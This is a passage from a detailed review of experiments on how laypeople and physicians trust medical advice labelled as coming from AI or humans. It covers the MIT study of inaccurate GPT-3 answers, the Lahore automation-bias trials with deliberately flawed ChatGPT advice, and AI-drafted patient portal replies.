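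### Label experiments from 2025 and 2026

The Würzburg experiments were run when medical chatbots were still new to most people. If familiarity removes the label effect, later experiments should find a smaller one. The best evidence on this comes from *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), a survey of 1,502 American adults conducted in July 2025. Participants read advice on eggs and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. They believed it came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

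For the cholesterol and chest discomfort cases, average credibility on a 5-point scale was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the two AI labels scored roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations lower than the human nurse, a gap at least as large as the drop in reliability in Würzburg. The gaps were smaller, at about 0.2 standard deviations, when participants said whether the patient should take the advice. That is below the Würzburg figure for willingness, but the question was different and the human was a nurse instead of a doctor. The experiment provides little evidence that the label effect had shrunk by mid-2025.

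Experience with AI did not seem to close the gap either, since people who had used generative AI more gave higher ratings to every source, including the human nurse. Attitudes to medicine made more difference. The more participants doubted doctors and trusted their own judgement about health, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, though this did not hold for ChatGPT.

The content of the advice mattered at least as much as the label. Landrum and colleagues wrote two accurate versions of the cholesterol and chest discomfort advice, one that matched common expectations and one that did not. In the surprising version, the person with chest discomfort learned that a heart attack was unlikely and that they should treat acid reflux. Surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, regardless of the author label. A layperson may therefore reject good advice from an AI because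 it is surprising, just as they would if it came from a nurse.

Two other experiments found no label effect, but many of their participants missed the label. In a German study by König and colleagues, 774 people read a short nutrition text by ChatGPT, either with a note naming ChatGPT as the author or with no stated source. Hedrih reports in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* that ratings did not differ significantly, but 59% of those shown the note later said the text had named no source. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no effect in its first experiment, on relationship advice, where 31% of participants failed a recall check.

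Inattention could easily hide an effect as large as the one found in Würzburg. Only about 36% of the Germans shown the note noticed it and correctly recalled that it named an AI. If the label affected only those readers, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.10 across the group. Detecting that reliably would take about 1,600 people per group, roughly four times as many as the study had.

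Landrum and colleagues, Ruben and colleagues, and the second Würzburg experiment all excluded participants who could not name the stated author. Their results describe people who noticed the label, so outside the laboratory, a disclosure in small print that most patients overlook would probably have a much weaker effect.

Doctors may respond differently from the public. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. This may be because labels matter most to readers who cannot assess the advice themselves.

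Expertise may not remove the preference for human advice, though. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read unlabelled psychological advice and could not tell which answers an AI had written. About 94% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert, but some may have guessed that an expert wrote whichever answer they already liked better.

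## The MIT experiments on accurate and inaccurate AI answers

Unlike the Duke and Würzburg researchers, a group led from the MIT Media Lab showed laypeople some inaccurate answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from about 300 people and found that they trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as answers from doctors. NEJM AI published the work in 2025. In a summary on its website, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, the lab attributes the problem to too much trust in AI. The data fit better with readers having trouble detecting errors, whoever they thought had written the answer.

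### How physicians sorted the answers

Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions and the physicians' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. The questions were spread evenly over six areas of medicine, such as symptoms, medication and surgery. GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answered the same questions.

Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco then judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate, choosing "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose "No" and at most two chose "Maybe", and as low accuracy if most chose "Maybe" or "No". By this rule, 84 answers were high accuracy and 66 were low accuracy.

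An answer could go into the low-accuracy group without any physician calling it inaccurate. A vote of "Maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, and an answer with three votes for "Maybe" and one for "Yes" went into the low group. The physicians also knew that an AI had written all the answers, which probably affected their verdicts.

One published example shows how hard the lay reader's task was. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". The two answers conflict, but a reader who saw only GPT-3's answer would find nothing in its wording to suggest a problem.

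Shekar and colleagues selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones. They recruited 100 people for each experiment through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and each person read ten of the answers, chosen at random.

### Guessing who wrote each answer

In the first experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones, so they guessed "AI" about half the time for all three types of answer. Their confidence averaged around 3.9 out of 5 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

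People may find newer chatbots' answers easier to recognise than GPT-3's. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to real questions about medication. The median ChatGPT answer was 186 words long, and the median physician's answer was 77. Evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised ChatGPT's answers in 209 of 210 cases. In the MIT experiments, GPT-3's answers were about as short as the doctors', so participants could not use length, the most obvious clue, to tell them apart.

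### Trust when nobody knew the source

In the second experiment, 96 other people rated the answers without being told who had written them. The ratings below are averages on a 5-point scale, except for the last row, which shows the share of answers that participants called valid.

| Rating | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
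| I understand the response | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |

Participants trusted accurate AI answers significantly more than doctors' answers. Their trust in inaccurate AI answers did not differ significantly from their trust in doctors' answers or in accurate AI answers.

The experiment did not establish a preference for the inaccurate AI answers, although the trade publication DHInsights reported that the preference for AI "held up even when the AI's guidance was incorrect". *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) correctly described the ratings of inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers as similar, despite the word "overtrust" in its headline.

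The experiment shows that people are poor at detecting errors. They called 87% of the inaccurate answers valid, which would be a serious problem if they acted on those answers. Trust in AI cannot explain the ratings, because nobody in the experiment knew which answers came from an AI. Participants may have noticed some difference in quality, since the accurate answers scored higher on every row of the table. With 30 answers of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

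Participants also called 19% of the doctors' answers invalid, compared with 13% of the inaccurate AI answers. Physicians rated the doctors' answers highly for accuracy, so at least part of the problem is that participants trusted the doctors' answers too little.

Shekar and colleagues write in their summary that participants showed a high tendency to follow "potentially harmful" advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. The experiment supports neither claim well. The physicians scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and how definite they were, but not for harm, and nobody judged which of the imagined patients needed care. The tendency to seek medical attention was 3.66 after inaccurate AI answers, 3.56 after accurate ones and 3.42 after doctors' answers, and these differences were not significant.

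The question about following advice has another weakness. It began by telling participants to imagine that they were asking their own doctor, so those who said they would follow an answer may have been expressing trust in their doctor.

### Trust under three labels

In the third experiment, 100 people rated answers under a stated source. A message at the start said that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. Shekar and colleagues assigned these labels at random, regardless of who had written the answers. The average trust ratings were:

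| Text | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Inaccurate AI | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctors | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

Participants trusted accurate AI answers 0.45 points more under the doctor's label than under the AI label, a significant difference. For inaccurate answers, the gap was 0.16 points and not significant. As in Würzburg, adding a doctor to the AI label did not restore trust.

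This experiment meets all three conditions for a strict test of automation bias, because participants knew the stated source, some answers were inaccurate, and the same answers also appeared under a human label. Participants did not show automation bias, which would have made them accept inaccurate answers more readily when they believed an AI wrote them. Trust in the inaccurate answers was slightly lower under the AI label, and willingness to follow them was 3.69 under both labels. Participants called 88% of the inaccurate answers valid under the AI label and 86% under the doctor label.

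Participants still accepted most of the inaccurate answers, whether they thought a machine or a doctor had written them. The title is fair if "overtrust" means trusting inaccurate answers too much, subject to the doubts about how the physicians sorted the answers. But if it means trusting answers too much because they come from an AI, the label experiment points slightly the other way.

The experiment is too small to show whether the AI label changed trust in inaccurate answers. Only about 33 people saw each label, and each read about three inaccurate answers. The spread of the scores suggests a margin of error of about 0.3 points on each difference between labels. The AI label could therefore have lowered trust in inaccurate answers by as much as it did for accurate ones, or raised it slightly. The published questionnaire also did not ask participants to recall the label, so some may have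 missed it.

In the table, people trusted accurate answers 0.46 points more than inaccurate ones under the doctor's label, but only 0.17 points more under the AI label. If this pattern is real, the AI label made people less discerning, because it mainly reduced trust in accurate answers. Shekar and colleagues suggest that trust rises most when a good answer and a desirable source come together. But the small sample makes the pattern hard to interpret. The researchers also analysed accurate and inaccurate answers separately and did not report a test of whether the label's effect differed between them. Finding a significant effect for one type of answer and not the other does not establish that difference.

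### Physicians who knew the source

Physicians can also rate answers lower when they know AI wrote them. Shekar and colleagues asked three of their four original physicians to rate both the doctors' answers and the AI answers, knowing which were which. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source. Each answer received three ratings under each condition, which add up to an accuracy score from 3 to 9.

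| | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Physicians did not know the source | 8.24 | 8.11 |

The two groups of physicians gave the doctors' answers similar ratings, but their ratings of the AI answers differed by more than a point. The AI answers scored significantly lower than the doctors' only when the physicians knew that an AI had written them. Completeness ratings showed the same pattern.

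Nine physicians are too few to represent the profession. The differences are highly statistically significant, but the tests treat the 150 answers as the sample, so they cannot show that another three physicians would rate AI as harshly. The physicians who knew the source may have been right. Someone who expects mistakes from a machine may read its answers more closely and find real errors that other readers miss.

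Whichever group was right, the result casts doubt on whether all the answers labeled inaccurate were inaccurate. Physicians who didn't know the source gave the AI answers an average of 8.11 out of 9. With that average, at most 44 of the 150 answers could have scored 6 or less, the cut-off for low accuracy with three raters. The original physicians had put 66 answers in the low-accuracy group, using a slightly stricter cut-off. Some of the answers that laypeople failed to reject may therefore have been acceptable.

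Other research on medical AI could have the same problem. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people rated LLM output. Only 41 reported that the raters did not know the source, 20 reported that the raters knew it, and most of the rest did not report either way.

A larger experiment tested how the label affects doctors' decisions as well as their ratings. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor read eight cases, two of them with wrong advice.

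Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. The other doctors showed no significant difference, like the internal medicine faculty in the later study of AI consultation advice. The radiologists were also better judges of the advice, marking the wrong advice down more than twice as much as the other doctors did. This counts against the idea that labels matter most to readers who cannot assess advice themselves.

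Despite their lower opinion of the AI, both groups made significantly worse diagnoses after wrong advice, and the stated source made no significant difference. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied too much on advice in general. One possible reason is that a suggested diagnosis, even from a colleague, leads doctors to look for signs that confirm it. The experiment is the clearest evidence that people can rate advice lower when it is labelled as AI and still be misled by it, though the participants were doctors reading X-rays, not patients reading messages.

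Psychiatrists showed a pattern like the one in the MIT label experiment. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues gave 83 psychiatrists and trainees notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Some recommendations were wrong, such as the one for the second visit, which was to reduce the dose of a drug that was helping. Participants who believed an AI had produced the recommendations rated them lower than participants who believed a psychiatrist had, but only when the recommendations were correct.

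Maslej and colleagues suggest that a wrong recommendation makes psychiatrists think harder about its content, so they rely less on the label as a shortcut. That is plausible for specialists but a weaker explanation for the laypeople in the MIT experiments, who showed little sign of noticing which answers were inaccurate. Psychiatrists rated note summaries lower when they carried the AI label, whether the summary was good or bad.

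Some groups of doctors do not penalise AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors received only correct advice and rated it higher when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a radiologist. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found that five hospital physicians in Israel were equally satisfied with LLM answers whether or not they knew the source. That comparison is less direct, because the physicians questioned the models themselves when they knew the source, but received answers to different questions, prepared by researchers, when they did not. Doctors' reactions to the label seem to depend on their specialty and the task, and perhaps on when researchers asked them.

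### Why readers like AI text

Laypeople in the MIT experiments preferred accurate AI answers when the answers had no label, so something in the text must have appealed to them, and the obvious candidate is length. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' actual replies to 59 messages from Stanford patients with replies written by an LLM. Thirty volunteers rated their satisfaction at 3.96 out of 5 for the AI replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters, and the clinicians' averaged 254.

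Longer replies from clinicians tended to satisfy readers more, but longer AI replies did not. Extra length may help only until a reply seems adequate, and most of the AI replies would already have passed that point. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because replies from endocrinologists were about two and a half times as long as those from internal medicine clinicians, yet satisfaction was about the same (2.90 and 2.94).

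The Stanford comparison favoured the AI in other ways. Kim and colleagues tried several combinations of models and instructions and used the one clinicians rated best, while the human replies were ones that busy clinicians had already sent. Those clinicians were also writing to their own patients. A short reply may be enough for a patient who remembers the last appointment but seem curt to a volunteer who knows nothing about it.

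In the MIT experiments, the doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the accurate AI answers 44 and the inaccurate ones 40. The three groups did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or scores on a standard readability formula. Yet participants rated their understanding about half a point higher for the AI answers than for the doctors' answers.

Readability formulas rely on the length of words and sentences, so they miss some of what makes a text hard to follow. One doctor's published answer, on how to tape an athlete's fingers, has several misspellings and loosely connected sentences. Another begins by repeating the whole question. GPT-3's answers to the same questions are in tidy, complete sentences. This difference could explain why participants found the AI answers clearer, though Shekar and colleagues did not test that explanation. Participants understood the inaccurate AI answers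 almost as well as the accurate ones, so an answer's clarity did not indicate whether it was accurate.

Tone and thoroughness matter as well. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment with Reddit questions, coders scored the answers on 13 features. ChatGPT's answers scored higher than physicians' on ten, including attention to the patient's own situation, reassurance, clear structure and encouragement to follow up. The use of medical jargon did not differ. Readers found answers from either source more empathic when they contained more reassuring, attentive language. The coded features explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for physicians' answers but only 22% for ChatGPT's.

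*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pooled four studies and estimated the AI's advantage in empathy at about one standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). That is a large effect, but the interval is wide because the studies' results varied so much, and the review found no randomised trials.

Completeness may matter more than clarity. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. They scored the LLM's answers much higher than the physicians' for completeness (4.5 against 3.4), but only slightly higher for clarity (4.8 against 4.6). They found the physicians' answers somewhat too short and the LLM's a little too long, scoring them 2.4 and 3.4 on a scale where 3 was the ideal length.

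If length, layout and care explain most of the preference for AI text, it should shrink when human writers match the AI on them. The Croatian eye patients, who read explanations of similar length in the same format, had no general preference for AI text. In the blind stage of their study, Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave human and LLM answers the same layout, length and language style. Physicians rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability, clarity and new information, though overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. The human writers were researchers trained in literature reviews, who presumably had more time than a clinician answering messages between appointments.

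Few comparisons control for length this way. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, published in August 2026, the AI's reply was about 290 words and the human's was about 55.

*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians often replied to a patient's first message with a series of questions, while chatbots listed possible explanations from most to least likely. The chatbots' replies were longer and harder to read, but they gave the patient an answer. This difference may also lower physicians' scores, because someone rating a single reply for completeness will probably prefer the list, even when a doctor needs more information before giving safe advice.

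## The Lahore trials of doctors given wrong diagnostic suggestions

The laypeople in the MIT experiments accepted most of the wrong answers they read, but few had the knowledge to reject them. Two randomised trials run from Lahore, Pakistan, tested whether doctors, who have that knowledge, use it when ChatGPT gives them wrong diagnostic advice. Such trials are usually compared with the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists.

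### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked radiologists to sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for describing breast images and helping doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it before wrong ones appeared among the next 40.

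| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience made a difference only when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. That error would tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

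The fall from 80% to 20% partly reflects the help that correct suggestions gave. Because nobody in the experiment worked without AI, the fall doesn't show how much worse a radiologist does with a faulty AI than alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These misses were errors of omission, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI mistakes.

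Doctors may be harder to sway once they have committed to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times, giving up a right answer in 38 cases and a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't change how often they gave up right answers, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% rate (38 of 560) is not directly comparable with Dratsch's figures, because its denominator includes assessments where the AI was right.

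In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reasons. The Lahore researchers later studied physicians who had taken a course on LLMs, and then tested confidence signals.

### Trained physicians and flawed advice

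Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran the first trial between June and August 2025, and NEJM AI published it in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports on 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

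Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unmodified recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

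For each case, physicians listed three leading diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. A copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah (2025) gives the points:

- 18 for the most accurate final diagnosis, or 9 for a reasonable one
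- 1 for each plausible diagnosis on the list
- 1 for each correct supporting or opposing finding
- 1 for each correct next step, or half a point if it was partly correct

If each listed diagnosis can earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum score is 30, and the final diagnosis accounts for 60% of it. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), a plan registered before the trial began, gave the final diagnosis at most 2 points, which on the same assumption is 2 out of 23, or about 9%.

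The preprint gives these results:

| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The choice of weights probably enlarged the drop in the overall score. Before adjustment, the final diagnosis score fell by 14.4 points and the overall score by 11.6. If the final diagnosis makes up 60% of the total, the other parts fell by only about 7 points, so the earlier weights would have produced a smaller drop. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the weights, because physicians who received flawed advice also chose the right diagnosis less often.

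In another way, the averages understate the problem. They cover all six cases, but the two groups received different advice in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, flawed advice lowered overall scores by about 28 points and final-diagnosis scores by about 37 points in the cases where it appeared. The second figure is close to the fall among Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. Both figures include physicians who never opened ChatGPT's recommendations and so could not have been misled by them.

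Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial had no group working without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. How much correct advice helps physicians is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes. Those with conventional resources scored a median of 74%, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%. The physicians gained little from GPT-4, although it scored 92% alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a much larger benefit, with the accuracy of 46 physicians rising from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with an LLM.

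The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken it. The course did not prevent the errors, but physicians without the training might have done worse.

### Whether the source of the error matters

In a critique of the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the trial does not isolate automation bias. If a respected colleague's referral letter attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle, the doctor who reads it may look less hard for signs of a heart attack.

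Settling the matter would require the human comparison that most clinical studies of automation bias lack. Physicians would see either right or flawed recommendations, with identical wording, attributed to either ChatGPT or a senior colleague. Automation bias in the strict sense would then be the difference between two falls:

(fall caused by flawed advice under the ChatGPT label) − (fall caused by flawed advice under the colleague label)

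If flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a colleague, the difference between the labels would be zero, and the problem would be advice in general. If it lowered scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and 6 under the colleague's, 8 points of the loss would come from trusting a machine more than a person. The difference could also be negative if physicians checked ChatGPT's advice more carefully than the colleague's. Adding a group that received no advice would show whether physicians do worse with flawed recommendations than on their own.

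Such a trial would need about 176 physicians instead of 44, because estimating a difference between two differences as precisely as a single difference takes about four times as many participants.

The available evidence supports the critics. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether they believed it came from an AI or from a radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that such over-reliance is not specific to machines and may reflect how clinicians take advice when they are uncertain. However, Gaube's doctors read brief advice about images, and a long, fluent explanation from an LLM might affect doctors differently.

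One can defend the trial by pointing to its registered aim. The researchers defined automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions, and planned to measure it by the gap in scores between the two groups. Under that broader definition, they found automation bias. The danger to patients is also the same under either definition. A patient whose doctor passes on ChatGPT's mistake, whether in a diagnosis or in an uncorrected AI draft, is no better off if the doctor would also have accepted that mistake from a colleague.

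The best remedy depends on why wrong suggestions mislead doctors. If doctors trust machines too much, teaching them that LLMs make mistakes should help. If a suggested diagnosis from any source narrows their thinking, they may need to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, as the pathologists did. The Lahore physicians had learned to evaluate LLM output and were still misled. This fits the second explanation somewhat better, but the evidence is weak because there was no untrained group to compare them with.

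### Accuracy figures and coloured signals

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested nudges as a different remedy. A nudge changes how people see a choice, steering them without restricting what they can do. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for both groups. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues.

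The registry entry of the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the cues worked. When a physician opened the recommendation, a figure at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below it, a coloured signal showed how much confidence three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had in that particular recommendation, on average:

- Red meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
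- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three were 100% confident.

For example, if ChatGPT were right 85% of the time and the three models rated a recommendation 60%, 70% and 80%, the average of 70% would produce a red signal.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or almost as large as the loss in the first trial. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things, so their results don't show that the cues repaired about half of that loss.

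Since the same physicians saw both cues, the trial cannot separate their effects. The coloured signal seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure is the same for every case. It can make a physician more suspicious but cannot indicate which recommendation to reject. The overall score also does not show whether the physicians only rejected more of the wrong advice or also came to doubt some of the right advice.

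The signal also came from AI. A physician could have scored better by following it without thinking any harder about the case, and would then have relied on three AIs instead of one. That may be an improvement if the three are usually right about ChatGPT's errors. But the researchers had inserted these errors themselves, and an LLM may spot an inserted error more easily than one it would have made too. If several models share a mistaken belief, a wrong recommendation could receive a green signal. The benefit may therefore be smaller for mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

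Other cues can make physicians more trusting. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested an LLM that cited sources for its answers, and measured relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer when the AI's was wrong).

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
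| Relative AI reliance | 34% | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | 92% | 35% |

The two figures add up to 126% without a supporting citation and 112% with one. A total of about 100% would mean that physicians could not tell right advice from wrong, so they had some ability to do so in both situations. But a citation was mostly associated with accepting more advice, whether right or wrong.

The citations may not have changed the physicians' minds. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already convinced by an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

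### Physicians who saw their patients' outcomes

Outside an experiment, doctors can often see how their patients fare, which might show them that an AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

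The AI's classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever group they were in. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

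| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians judged the drug almost perfectly for the "low sensitivity" patients and overrated it for the others. They still withheld it from 44% of the "low sensitivity" patients, even though it was effective. In the second, they overrated a useless drug for both groups. The AI's classification cannot explain all of that error, because people often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The gap between the groups, about 20 points in both experiments, is a better measure of the classification's effect.

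The physicians' choices helped hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the stated recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. The AI would therefore seem right to a physician who kept a rough count of recoveries. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were the same in both groups.

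Some of this reliance was reasonable. With so few patients, chance alone would often produce a difference of 14 points or more between the recovery rates of the two treated groups, so one physician's experience was weak evidence against the classification. But few physicians in the second experiment could have seen results that justified the rating of 67.6 for a drug with no effect, even allowing for the small number of patients they left untreated.

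After treating all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly affected how they used or judged the drug. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians with more favourable views of AI to follow its classification more closely, as participants with such views did in the data-labelling experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*. With 105 physicians, they could have missed a modest relationship, but physicians who expressed scepticism on the questionnaire did not reliably show it in their treatment decisions.

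Vinas and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to clinical work. Physicians normally know a patient's history and have more than two options. The instructions did not say whether the AI had been validated, and the participants probably assumed it had. Many doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is sensible when those classifications have been properly tested.

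The same researchers had earlier run the two experiments with members of the public, without attributing the classification to an AI. Those participants also treated the "high sensitivity" patients more often and believed the drug worked better for those patients. Medical training therefore seems to have offered little protection. The earlier result also supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since people followed a wrong classification without being told it came from a machine.

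## A simulation of doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Physicians in the Lahore trials gave their answers to researchers, so any mistakes they took from ChatGPT did not reach patients. A clinician who misses an error in an AI draft sends it to a patient, who sees only the finished message. Biro and colleagues simulated this check in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. For each error, at least 13 of the 20 failed to correct it. Yet clinicians in live use discard most AI drafts, which would be unexpected if they trusted the drafts too much.

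### How an AI draft reaches a patient

Health systems introduced AI drafts to cope with a growing number of messages. Americans averaged 2.2 portal messages a year in early 2020 and 5.4 in late 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*. Two hospitals that adopted drafts early were Stanford, which Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, and the university hospital in Groningen in the Netherlands, the setting for Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Both used software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and the steps were much the same:

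1. A patient sends a message through the portal. Stanford's system skipped messages that had attachments, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.
2. An LLM sorts the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
3. A more capable LLM receives the message, instructions for that category and details from the patient's record, and writes a draft.
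4. The clinician sees the message and the draft together, and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank page.
5. The clinician edits the reply and sends it.

The Groningen software requires clinicians to open a draft for review before sending it, but it cannot make them read it closely. This review matters for regulation. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues treat the tool as outside European medical device rules because it gives no clinical decision support, and add that a clinician always reviews its output. California's disclosure law exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed.

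### The errors that physicians missed

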